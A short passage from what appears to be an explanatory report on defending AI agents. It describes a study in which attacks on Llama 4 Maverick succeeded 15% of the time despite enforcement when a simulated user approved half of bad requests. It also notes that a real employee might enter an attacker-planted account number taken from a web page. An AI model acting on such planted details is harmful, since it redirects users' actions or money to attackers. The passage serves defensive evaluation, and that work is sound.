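Without such a registry, the protection depends on the person who answers the agent's questions. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 15% of the time despite enforcement. The simulated user also always gave the right account number when the agent asked for one, whereas a real employee might look it up on Northfield's page and type in 4417.
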